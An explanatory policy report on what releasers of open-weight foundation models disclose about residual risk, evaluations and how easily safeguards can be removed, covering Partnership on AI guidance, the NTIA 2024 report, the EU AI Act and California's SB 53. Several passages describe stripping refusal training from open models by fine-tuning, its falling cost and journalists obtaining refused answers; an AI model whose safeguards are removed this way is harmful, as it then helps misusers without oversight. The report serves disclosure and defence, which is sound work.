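# Voluntary guidance on risk disclosure for open foundation model releases

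## What an open release leaves to be disclosed

A foundation model is a large AI model, expensive to train, that other people adapt to many uses, such as chatbots, coding tools or translation. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others, including Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, have released open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Since 2023, several organizations, including the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, have considered what developers should disclose about such releases. Their guidance is voluntary and covers the risks that remain after release, the tests the developer ran, and how easily a user can undo the protections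 built into the model.

"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, although the press often treats them as the same. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all public without restriction. Most public models fall in between. Their weights are available, but their training data and training code are not, and the licence may restrict use, as Meta's Llama licences do.

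There are good reasons to publish weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside server. Developers can adapt it to languages with too few speakers to interest large companies, and far more researchers can look for its faults. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so both the benefits and the potential for misuse are considerable.

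### What publishing the weights changes

A company that serves a model from its own computers can take it down or correct it for every user at once, since they all use the same copy. A releaser (the organisation that trained the model and published its weights) can do neither. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the files, which Bengio and colleagues think is a real barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who saved a copy can still use it or upload it elsewhere. If the releaser later finds a flaw and publishes a repaired version, the old version stays in circulation, and products built on it keep the flaw until their developers choose to replace the old version.

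The releaser also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. A company with a hosted service can log requests, screen inputs and outputs, and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but a releaser can't do any of this for a copy on somebody's laptop. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the companies behind open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used". Researchers are working on ways to mark weights so that they can trace models derived from them, but making the marks survive modification is still an open problem.

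Safeguards are anything built into or shipped with a model to prevent harmful use. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or add a content filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers. Users of a hosted service can't change these safeguards and have to find wording that gets past them. Users with open weights can run the model without the filter. Refusal training works by adjusting the weights, so anyone able to adjust them can undo it.

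Filtering the training data is harder to undo, because the model never learned the material. Bengio and colleagues report that it can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Attempts to remove a capability after the model has learned it have been less successful. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in an update published a few months earlier in *International AI Safety Report* that researchers had reversed such attempts with very little new data, and they judged the technical protections for open-weight models immature overall.

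Removing safeguards has become cheaper. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with one recent technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI that the job used to need a senior specialist and now needs a laptop costing around $400. His company sells safety testing, so he has some interest in the problem looking large. But Financial Times journalists tried it themselves and got answers from a modified Meta model that the original had refused to give, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026). The figure of 6,000 is a count of uploads, and nobody is able to monitor how many people use these models for harm.

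### Residual risks, evaluations and safeguard removability

An organization can do little about an open model after releasing it, so the documentation it publishes at release matters more than it would for a hosted service.

One question is whether the disclosure describes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the releaser's safeguards, including the risk that someone removes them. For example, a releaser might write, "With its refusals removed, this model can write convincing scam messages in thirty languages, and we cannot prevent that use." The risk of removal matters most in this definition because a releaser that assumes its safeguards will stay in place can honestly list very few remaining risks, and that list will be wrong for any copy whose safeguards have been removed.

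An open release also leaves the releaser to disclose which evaluations it ran, on which version of the model, and with what results. Another invented example is: "We gave 400 computer-security exercises to the released model and to a copy without refusals. The released model solved 12% and the copy solved 31%." Only the second figure measures the capability a determined misuser would have. Bengio and colleagues write that developers should not release open weights without assessing the risks, and that the established tests for closed models are not enough because bad actors can retrain the model. The extra step is a safeguard-removal test, in which the releaser modifies its own model as a hostile user might and then measures what it can do. Other authors call much the same exercise "tampering evaluations" or "malicious fine-tuning."

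The remaining item is safeguard removability, which is how much effort, money and skill it takes to undo the safeguards once the weights are public. A releaser might write, "One of our engineers undid the refusal training in two days, using $200 of rented computing." Publishing this would not help an attacker much, because it reveals only the time and money required, and where the tools are already public, an attacker could find that out in an evening.

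A more serious problem is that the number can make a release look safer than it is. It gives the cost of the cheapest method the releaser found before it stopped looking. Other people will keep looking, so the number is only an upper bound on an attacker's cost. Bengio and colleagues add that it is still hard to test reliably how robust safeguards are. The figure still has some value, but a releaser ought to date it and state who made the attempt and how long they had.

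### Why a refusal rate tells so little

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is easy to measure and partly indicates how safe an unmodified model is.

Suppose two models each refuse 98 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions, but only the first model's developer kept the relevant chemistry out of the training data. Someone then removes the refusals from both models, and each attempts all 100 questions. The first answers 10 correctly and the second answers 70. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one described above. The models' original refusal rates were identical, so they did not show this difference in what the models could supply.

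The refusal rate measures how often a model declines to answer. Removing the safeguards changes that rate, and the quality of the answers is what matters afterwards. Refusals can also make a dangerous model appear to lack knowledge. If a tester examines it on dangerous topics and marks every refusal as a wrong answer, the score is close to zero, and a reader may conclude that the model is incapable.

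The refusal rate is still useful. Bengio and colleagues point out that many people lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. A company building a customer-service assistant will also want to know how the model behaves without modification. But downloading a copy that someone else has modified takes no skill, so the availability of such copies shrinks the group for whom the published rate holds.

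### Residual risk and marginal risk

Releasers and their critics often misunderstand each other because some mean residual risk and others mean marginal risk. Residual risk is what could still go wrong with a model, with or without safeguards. Marginal risk is the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already allow. If a modified model can help somebody write malicious code, that is part of its residual risk. If three models already on Hugging Face help just as well, the marginal risk of releasing it may be close to zero, but its residual risk is unchanged.

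Marginal risk is the more sensible measure for deciding whether a particular release makes the world more dangerous. But the result depends on what the release is compared with, and if the releaser writes the document, the releaser chooses the comparison. For example, comparing a modified open model with a closed one of equal ability leaves out the closed model's filters and the company's ability to shut down accounts. Readers therefore need to know which comparison the releaser made.

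Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each increase looks acceptable. If ten releases each add 5% to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by about 63%, though no releaser reported an increase of more than 5%. A statement of residual risk guards against this because it includes the risk carried over from earlier releases.

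### The model card and its readers

These disclosures usually appear in the model card, the document published with a model that describes its uses, limits and test results. Longer versions are called system cards. A card for an open-weight model has several kinds of reader, who want different things from it.

Adopters, the developers who build products on the model, inherit its faults. They need to know its limits and whether a safeguard is built into the weights or is a separate filter that they must install themselves. An adopter who doesn't know this may launch a product without a filter, believing that it has one.

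Hosting sites have to decide what to do with modified copies. Their terms of service can allow them to remove models altered for harmful purposes, and it helps them to know in advance how easily such copies can be made and what they could do. A percentage alone is of little use to researchers, who want enough detail to repeat the test: the model version, the questions, the scoring, and what the testers did to the model beforehand.

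Governments have an interest in both residual and marginal risk, but their main difficulty is timing. A card published with the weights comes too late to affect their decision about that release, though it can inform their next one. Bengio and colleagues mention that releasers could get around this by giving auditors full access before release or by releasing the model in stages to progressively larger groups. Both require the releaser to disclose something before the public can download anything.

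### What the law requires, and what it leaves voluntary

In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly the Act's term for foundation models. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which carries the text as at 27 July 2026, lists four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the EU's AI Office; explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; and publish a summary of the training content. The first two do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model has "systemic risk". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of models with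 systemic risk must also run evaluations and adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, although providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page describes as a "voluntary tool". The page lists Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories, but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial online copy of the full text. Under the code, signatories with systemic-risk models send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before placing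 it on the market, but they publish summaries only "as necessary". They must also protect such a model's weights against theft, but only until they publish them.

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, is closer to an ordinary disclosure law. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill called its approach "very light-touch". It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and The National Law Review notes that the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. DLA Piper (2025) lists the minimum contents as the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise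 their assessments of catastrophic risk, as Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* explains. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation, according to the bill's text on ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) page. The state's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first review of the definitions by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* page.

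For most open releases, telling the public about risk is still voluntary in December 2026. A company whose models all fall below both thresholds and are released under a free licence must give the European public a summary of its training content, but has no duties under SB 53. Above the European threshold, a company must test for systemic risks and answer to the AI Office, but the public may see no more than a summary. Only the large developers under SB 53 must publish something about catastrophic risk, again in summary. Neither the duties in Article 53 nor the minimum contents of California's transparency report include safeguard removability, so a developer that publishes what it took to remove its own model's safeguards will usually be doing so by choice.

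## The Partnership on AI guidance of 2023 and 2024

The Partnership on AI (PAI) published voluntary guidance before either of these laws passed. Its members are companies, universities, civil society groups and media organizations. On 24 October 2023, about a week before the first global summit on AI safety, it released guidelines for "model providers", its term for organizations that train foundation models, whether or not they publish the weights. Partnership on AI (2023) called the guidance "guidelines for voluntary action" and invited public comments until January 2024.

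Madhulika Srikumar, lead for AI safety at the Partnership on AI (PAI), led the work. More than 40 institutions took part, according to the guidance website, *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The working group had 15 named members, eight of whom worked for AI developers: Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had no members in the group. The people who would have to run the tests therefore helped decide which tests to ask for, which probably kept the demands practical and may also have kept them modest. PAI states that the text does not represent the views of the contributors or their organizations, so taking part did not commit any company to following it.

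The launch announcement quoted eight supporters, including Joelle Pineau of Meta, who called the guidance unusually comprehensive. All eight had held a post at PAI or sat on one of its committees, so their praise is weak evidence of what others who release models thought.

### How the guidance works

The 22 guidelines cover research, testing before release, monitoring afterwards and effects on society. Each is a short instruction, such as "Internally evaluate models for safety", with a list of practices under it. On the website, developers select their type of model and how they will release it to see the guidelines for that combination. All 22 appear for only one combination, a frontier model offered through the developer's own servers.

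The Partnership on AI (PAI) distinguishes three types of model. "Specialized" models do one narrow job, such as generating music. "Advanced" models can produce text, images or audio that people may mistake for the real thing, or could help with an attack if misused. This type includes chatbots, and PAI gives Llama as an example. It also includes narrow scientific and biological models, which is sensible because a model that designs proteins could be dangerous even if it can't hold a conversation. "Frontier" models go well beyond the current state of the art.

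The guidance lists four types of release. With open access, anyone can get the weights. With restricted access, people use the model through the developer's servers. A closed model stays inside the company, and a research release shares a limited model to demonstrate a technique. A developer whose model fits two types is meant to choose the more capable one.

Most guidelines have two levels of practice. Baseline practices are the "suggested minimum", and recommended practices go beyond it "where applicable". The names are a little confusing, because a releaser can meet the guidance without following any of the practices that PAI "recommends".

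### An openly released chat model

For example, a company about to publish the weights of a general chat model that is good but not ahead of the field would choose "Advanced" and "Open Access", and the selector would display 19 of the 22 guidelines. The three omitted guidelines apply only to frontier models. They cover developing a model in small, tested steps, disclosing the test plan before development begins, and measuring severe risks to the labour market.

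At the baseline level, the company would have to carry out these tests before release:

- Internal evaluations for fairness, interpretability and harmful outputs, covering both intended uses and unintended uses that it can foresee.
- A search for new risks, including "dangerous capabilities" such as persuasion, with an estimate of how likely and how serious they are.
- Red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults, by the company's own staff and by independent experts.
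- Evaluations by outside researchers and an independent audit, although PAI admits that reliable third-party auditing is still an unsolved problem.
- A test of whether users could circumvent the safety features after release, for example by retraining the model to counteract them.

The company would then have to publish a "key ingredient list", which can include the computing power used, the number of parameters, the architecture and the approach to training data. It would also publish the model's intended uses, performance, risks and limitations, what it did to reduce the risks, and how it tested the model, including the results and any gaps in the testing. Disclosing the gaps is useful because a reader of a model card can't otherwise tell whether the company tested for something and found nothing or never tested for it.

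Some of the 19 guidelines are poorly suited to an open release. The baseline includes testing for weaknesses that could let the model leak, which matters only until the company publishes the weights. It also includes a policy for retiring the model, although PAI notes that the company cannot shut down systems that others have built with the weights. The baseline does not cover marginal risk, so the company can follow it without saying how its model compares with what people can already download.

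A company with a "Specialized" model, such as a music generator, would see only ten guidelines, and several practices would move to the weaker level or be left out. The table lists the practices that matter most for disclosure.

| What the releaser does | "Advanced" open model | "Specialized" open model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests whether users can circumvent the safety features after release | Baseline | Recommended |
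| Gives outside researchers access for testing | Baseline | Not listed |
| Publishes test methods, results, limitations and gaps | Baseline | Baseline |
| Publishes risks, limitations and steps taken to reduce the risks | Baseline | Baseline |
| Explains intended uses, limitations and safe development to adopters | Baseline | Recommended |
| Publishes a licence prohibiting harmful uses | Baseline | Recommended |
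| Builds in safety features that users cannot easily remove | Baseline | Baseline, if applicable |
| Gives "appropriate transparency into safeguards" | Recommended | Recommended |

A company offering the same chat model only through its own servers would also see 19 guidelines. PAI asks that company to keep checking whether users can get past the safeguards with cleverly worded requests, but does not ask it to test for circumvention after release. This suggests that PAI includes the circumvention test because the weights will be public.

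### Whether the releaser must publish the removal result

Several baseline practices for open chat models together require the releaser to publish how easily its safeguards could be removed, although no single practice states this. The releaser has to test the potential for safety features "to be circumvented post-release", document its evaluation methods, results and limitations, and "integrate insights in public reporting". Under the guideline on public reporting, it has to publish methods, results, limitations and gaps for "any internal and external evaluations conducted prior to release". A circumvention test is an internal evaluation conducted before release, so its result belongs in the public documentation.

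This is the more natural reading because "any" is a broad word and the Partnership on AI wrote exceptions elsewhere when it wanted them. Its lists for frontier models allow developers to withhold the findings of outside evaluators, or parts of the key ingredient list, where sharing "carries sufficient risk of harm". The list for open chat models has no such exception.

A releaser that would rather not publish could also argue that "insights" means less than results. The request for test results begins with "details such as", which leaves some choice about what to include. The only practice specifically about disclosing safeguards is "Provide appropriate transparency into safeguards while protecting integrity", which PAI merely recommends. The releaser could claim that this line covers its safeguards and that the general line covers everything else.

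Even a cooperative releaser could satisfy the baseline with a sentence like "We found that further training can weaken the model's refusals," which is true of most open-weight models and gives an adopter very little information. PAI does not ask how much cost, time or skill this takes. It also does not ask what the model can do once the safeguards are gone, so the 2023 practice covers only half of a safeguard-removal test.

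The baseline has a similar problem with residual risk. It calls for "risks, limitations, and steps to mitigate risks" without specifying whether the releaser should describe the model with or without its safeguards. A releaser that describes only the unmodified model would arguably comply. PAI's definitions don't resolve this. PAI treats malicious use mainly as "application risk", which arises when others use the model, and says its guidance covers only some of those risks.

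### Safety features that "cannot be easily removed"

Another baseline practice makes it harder to be honest about the removal result. The Partnership on AI asks releasers of open models to embed safety features "that cannot be easily removed or bypassed post-release" in the model's architecture, its interfaces and its integrations with other software. But only features inside the model itself could meet this demand, since users can run the model without the interfaces and integrations.

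Thirteen months later, PAI issued a checklist for open releases of "Advanced" models, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It describes research on such features as "still in fairly early stages" and urges releasers to invest in it, although PAI had set the features as a minimum practice in 2023. One idea is a "self-destructing" model, which would stop working properly if someone tried to remove its safeguards.

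PAI never defined "easily" in the 2023 wording, so a releaser can't know whether it has complied. One could still defend the wording, because a safeguard that takes an expert a week to remove is better than one that takes a beginner an hour, and perhaps PAI meant to rule out only the second.

The demand also gives releasers a reason to withhold test results. If an engineer undoes a model's refusals in an afternoon during the circumvention test, publishing that result gives evidence that the releaser missed the baseline on safety features. A releaser that publishes nothing, or tests half-heartedly, looks more compliant, at least until outsiders run the test themselves. It would have been better to set reporting the result, whatever it was, as the baseline and robust safeguards as a goal.

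The 2024 checklist is stronger on training data than the 2023 practices for open chat models, which deal with data mainly as a source of bias. Under the checklist, releasers "should carefully curate and filter their training data" to reduce misuse, a protection that is harder to undo than refusal training. PAI's examples of what to remove are hate speech, explicit material, personal information and content that infringes copyright, with particular attention to sexual images of children. PAI leaves the list open-ended but does not mention dangerous chemistry or biology.

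### Frontier models and staged release

A developer that chooses "Frontier" and "Open Access" in the selector gets two short paragraphs instead of guidelines. They advise developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access". The Partnership on AI justifies this by saying that such models may have abilities that nobody has tested enough in use, so the risks of misuse are uncertain. It adds that open access "may become viable" later, if developers can demonstrate adequate safeguards.

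Stanford HAI's policy brief *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) summarised PAI's position as "recommending against open release for the most capable foundation models". This is a fair description of PAI's initial advice, but it leaves out that PAI expected the advice to change as practices matured.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), PAI's later report on open models, explains how a staged release would work. The developer first gives access to a few trusted partners, then to a wider group of researchers and developers, and eventually to the public. At each stage, the developer observes the effects and decides whether to continue. If testers in the second stage find that the model writes working malicious code, the developer can still add a filter for everyone or stop the rollout.

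PAI points out that a model released in stages may leak even from a small group. It also concedes that nobody has yet set out the levels of risk that should count against an open release, so a developer has no agreed test for moving to the next stage. The early stages also mostly show how people use the model while its safeguards are on. Six months without incident on a company's servers is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about copies whose refusals have been removed. Unless some trusted partners try removing the safeguards, the developer will reach the final stage without having examined the version that worries people most.

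It is also unclear which models count as frontier. The website gives four signs, and a model needs only one of them:

- It is significantly more capable than the current state of the art.
- Its size or training compute greatly exceeds current standards.
- It shows evidence of self-learning beyond that of current AI.
- Its developer lets it carry out commands or act directly in the real world, through an interface or application that it has released.

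Most open-weight models would not show the first sign, since they trail the best closed ones. The fourth is much broader and, read literally, covers a middling chat model if its developer also ships a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. It would cover many open-weight coding models of 2026, and PAI has no list of what their releasers should disclose. Those releasers could follow the frontier list for hosted models and add the circumvention test from the list for open chat models.

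### Sharing the duties after 2024

Public comments on the 2023 version persuaded the Partnership on AI (PAI) that it had placed too much responsibility on model providers alone. In April 2024, PAI and GitHub held a workshop with 50 experts to discuss who else should be responsible. PAI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* explains that several parties handle a model between training and use, and each has some control over it. That spring, PAI also asked for evidence-based measures tailored to particular risks in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024).

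The workshop led to the July 2024 report by Srikumar and colleagues, and the November checklist repeats its appendix almost word for word. The report calls the series of organizations involved a "value chain" and gives duties to four kinds of them. Model providers train the model and release the weights. Model adapters retrain it for a particular purpose, as when researchers turned Llama into the medical model Meditron. Hosting services, such as Hugging Face, make models available to download or run. Application developers build products for end users.

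Dividing the work among several parties might help limit the harm from sexual images of real people made without their consent. A model provider can screen its training data, and both the provider and developers who adapt its model can add filters. A hosting service can take down models adapted to make such images, and an application developer can detect the images and let users report them. Social media companies can limit how far the images spread. None of these steps is sufficient, particularly when someone runs a modified model at home, but the others can still help if one fails.

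The report sets out 15 strategies, of which ten aim to prevent harm, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Each has one or more main actors, and some also have secondary actors, who "should consider, adapt, or support" the strategy. For evaluations, model providers are the main actors, and adapters and application developers are secondary actors. Involving them makes sense because the provider's test results may not hold for an adapted version of the model.

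The most interesting addition for disclosure is a role for hosting services, which could check whether a model's documentation is complete, including its known limitations, and whether it shows that the model was appropriately tested. For some models, they could do this before accepting the upload. Being kept off Hugging Face would hurt a releaser more than ignoring PAI would. Srikumar and colleagues also give the case against checks before upload, which is that they suit software badly because developers change it constantly, and that they might make a host legally or practically more like a publisher than a neutral platform. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024) welcomed the report and counted some 1.6 million AI repositories on GitHub, which suggests how much work it would take to check everything.

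### Weaker wording in the open checklist

The Partnership on AI wrote its 2023 practices as commands, but turned many of them into options in the November 2024 checklist. For example, "Use pre-release red teaming methods" became "This can include using pre-release red teaming methods." Releasers "can" publish a licence prohibiting harmful uses, "can" give outside researchers access and "could" release in stages. PAI also removed the two levels, so it is no longer clear which practices make up the minimum. It kept "should" for some duties, including filtering training data, watching public forums for misuse and having a policy for retiring models.

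The checklist also has no counterpart to the 2023 guideline on public reporting. Its strategies include providing model cards that cover intended uses, limitations and ways to reduce misuse, and keeping records of outside evaluations, but not publishing the methods and results of tests. The transparency reports it mentions cover usage and rule violations, which the releaser of a downloadable model can hardly count. The argument that a releaser must publish its circumvention result therefore works only under the 2023 text.

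The checklist is firmer than the 2023 text in one respect. It relays a suggestion that open models should meet "a higher bar for evaluating risk of abuse or harm" than proprietary ones, because there are fewer ways to intervene after release. It also suggests that evaluations can include "fine-tuning a base model to maximize its propensity to perform undesirable actions". That is closer to a full safeguard-removal test, though propensity is how readily a model does something, not how well.

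For frontier models, PAI kept the commands, the baseline and recommended levels, and the guideline on public reporting in a checklist also titled *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Going by the checklists alone, a developer that keeps its weights private faces a clearer demand to publish test results than one that releases its weights. Frontier models may well deserve more scrutiny, but that doesn't explain why the demand for an open model's test results should disappear altogether.

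This is probably because the text began as a workshop report. The July report presented its division of duties as an "initial workshop consensus", and a report of a workshop naturally describes what people might do and what could go wrong. PAI then reissued the same wording as guidance, where "can" has a different effect. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, the post that announced the checklists, described the new material as "expanded guidance" and did not withdraw the 2023 lists, which the selector still displays. A releaser can therefore follow either version, so anyone who claims to follow PAI's guidance ought to state which one.

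It is hard to know how many releasers have followed either. In 2023 the Partnership on AI (PAI) planned to convene a group to apply the guidance through yearly case examples or a public reporting process. PAI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page lists six posts, the last from November 2024, and none of their titles suggests such examples or reporting. PAI did publish a report on information sharing in 2026.

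### Would disclosure help attackers?

PAI's wording about transparency "while protecting integrity" reflects a common worry that releasers who explain how their safeguards fail help people defeat them. The worry is more serious for open models than for ordinary software. Somebody who finds a flaw in a web browser can tell the developer, wait for the fix and then publish. With an open model, a description of the flaw stays useful to attackers for as long as the old copies work. Reporting in model cards how long safeguards took to remove would also let attackers compare models and choose one that took two hours over one that took two weeks.

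The main reply is that adopters need the information and cannot easily get it themselves. Srikumar and colleagues cite studies suggesting that when many organizations are in the chain, none may take responsibility, and they add that poor documentation makes this worse. They also distinguish misuse, such as deliberately removing safeguards, from reckless use by people who are misguided or uninformed. Secrecy makes reckless use more likely, though it might slow misuse a little.

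For example, a shop might retrain an open model on its customer-service records so that the model answers in the right tone. Srikumar and colleagues note that retraining can make a model less safe, depending on how it is done as well as on the person's intent. The shop could accidentally weaken the model's refusals and not find out until a customer does. If the model card included a warning that a small amount of retraining undoes the refusals, the shop would know to retest them or install a separate filter. An attacker gains much less from the same warning, because they can often download a copy without refusals anyway.

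Separating the result of a removal test from its method resolves much of the disagreement. The result is how long removal took, what it cost and what the model could do afterwards, while the method is the training data, settings and code the testers used. Adopters and hosting services need the result but can usually manage without the method. Where the method is new, the releaser has good reason to withhold it, or to share it only with other developers and researchers working on better safeguards. Either choice makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat, and giving a few independent testers the full details would only partly make up for that loss.

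Publishing a result is sometimes dangerous. If a releaser reported that a modified copy of its model gives expert help with growing a pathogen, attackers would learn that the model is worth modifying. But a releaser that thinks this result is too dangerous to publish should be even more worried about publishing the weights.

PAI's exception for findings that carry "sufficient risk of harm" could cover the harder cases, but it applies only to frontier models, and PAI does not define "sufficient". PAI also doesn't ask developers to disclose when they use the exception, so readers can't tell a withheld result from a test that was never run. A line in the model card stating that the releaser ran a removal test and withheld the details would fix this without helping an attacker.

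## The NTIA report of 2024 and the federal follow-up

The Partnership on AI's comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) was one of 332 that the agency received in 2024. NTIA is part of the US Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the department to consult the public about open-weight models and report to him on their risks and benefits, with recommendations for policy and regulation. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in July.

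The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model qualifies even if its developer releases it with safeguards, so the definition depends on what a modified copy could do.

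The size limit is less sensible. NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although it conceded that many capable open models are smaller. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks. The models that people use to make sexual images of children are also well below the limit.

### Neither restricting open weights nor ruling it out

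NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks and preparing to respond, and accepting or perhaps promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. A ban would stop researchers from learning about open models, might drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar weights. A hands-off policy would leave the government less able to understand new risks as they developed.

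This finding depends heavily on which risks NTIA counted. The agency looked only at marginal risk, so a risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation.

The last condition makes evidence very hard to get. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, and those studies can't measure what an unreleased model would add. NTIA acknowledged the problem and warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release, when nobody can take the weights back. Before release, only the developer and the people it gives access to can test the model, yet NTIA asked developers for their results in only one sentence, and indirectly.

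### Three steps, all for the government

The recommendations have three steps, and NTIA addressed all of them to the federal government.

The first step is to collect evidence. The government would encourage or require audits and transparency, conduct and fund research, and keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses. NTIA thought the most useful indicators would be "leading" ones, which warn of abilities that open models don't yet have.

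The second step is to evaluate the evidence. A central measure is the "policymaking runway", the time between a new ability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one. For example, if a closed model could first find serious software flaws in January and an open model could first do so in October, the runway would be nine months. NTIA also wanted better criteria than parameter count for deciding which models need attention. It listed ten factors, including training data, computing power, results on particular tasks and how many people use the model.

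The third step is to act if the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweigh the benefits. The government could forbid a developer to distribute a model in any form, allow access only through the developer's servers, or require hosting sites to keep the weights off their platforms. It could instead control something other than the weights, such as the physical materials for a weapon. NTIA did not examine in detail whether the government has the legal authority to take these measures, and some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights.

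NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Much of the plan is therefore to hire people and build expertise, which would take years even with steady political support.

### What Step 1 asks of releasers

In its executive summary, NTIA recommended that the government encourage standards and, "if appropriate", compel audits, disclosures and transparency for dual-use foundation models, including closed ones. This covers those who release open weights, but they would have no duty to comply until the government acted.

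The detailed recommendations are mostly about closed models. NTIA wanted independent or government audits of certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, and access to some of them for outside researchers. It reasoned that what closed models can do today is a good guide to what open models will do later, so auditing a leading closed model would give the government time to prepare.

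Only one sentence in this part of Step 1 deals with testing before an open release. In it, NTIA recommended that the government set criteria for which dual-use models need testing before their weights become widely available, with the results made public "to the extent possible". NTIA did not specify who would run the tests, whether the testers would remove the safeguards first, or who would decide how much to publish. Nothing in the report specified what a developer releasing a model in August 2024 should disclose.

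NTIA asked for evaluation results only for models that met criteria the government had not yet written. It did not instruct releasers to describe residual risks or to report how easily their models' safeguards could be removed.

Using closed models as a preview is still a reasonable idea. It puts the burden of audits on some of the richest companies, and it could warn the government about a dangerous ability while only a few firms control it. But an audit of a closed model can't show how hard it is to remove a particular open model's safeguards, or whether its developer kept dangerous material out of the training data. The preview also fails where no closed model is ahead, which could happen with specialised scientific models such as Evo, a biological design tool that NTIA thought met most of the criteria for a dual-use foundation model.

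### Why removable safeguards led to no disclosure duty

NTIA recognized that safeguards on open models are weak. It wrote that hostile users can remove them through fine-tuning (further training on new data) and then distribute the modified copy. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can screen customers' data, but a developer that releases an open model has no reliable equivalent. NTIA added that experts had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work.

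Experts would better understand how hard safeguards are to remove if each releaser published the time, skills and money it took to remove its own model's safeguards. NTIA did not propose requiring this and did not explain why, probably because the president had asked for advice on whether the government should restrict open weights in general. To answer that, NTIA could assume that safeguards could be removed from any open model. How long removal takes matters more to companies choosing between models, which were not NTIA's audience.

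Cost and confidentiality were probably factors too. NTIA warned that monitoring could burden smaller companies and that compelled disclosures could be "intrusive" and expose proprietary information. These are fair objections to broad audits, but much weaker ones to publishing the hours, cost and skill that removal took, which reveal almost nothing about how the company built its model. Measuring what the model can do afterwards is more expensive, particularly in biology, where judging the answers may require specialists.

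The marginal-risk approach supports testing new models with their safeguards off, because nobody can know how much risk a model adds without that test. But the focus on marginal risk may also have made safeguard-removal results seem unimportant, since one more model with removable safeguards may add little to the risk from those already in circulation.

### The monitoring template

In an appendix, NTIA worked through one example of a risk the government might monitor, which is that AI models let more people make a weapon. It stressed that this template illustrates a process and does not propose actual thresholds.

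The template has two indicators. One is the specialised knowledge that someone needs to make the weapon with the model's help, from a doctorate down to that of an average adult. The other is where that person can get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Each has four levels, which gives a grid of 16 boxes. Each box contains one or more possible responses:

- Do nothing.
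- Restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of models.
- Restrict access to specific materials.
- Put security controls on the fine-tuning that companies offer for closed models.

For example, if somebody with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

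Evaluators can find out how the law treats suppliers without the releaser's help. They need to test the model to score the knowledge indicator and to check whether the model suggests methods that use materials that are easier to buy. Once the weights are public, any competent team can do both, including on a copy without refusals. Before release, only the releaser and any testers it has admitted can do so. The knowledge indicator and half of the other indicator therefore depend on the releaser while the government could still stop the release.

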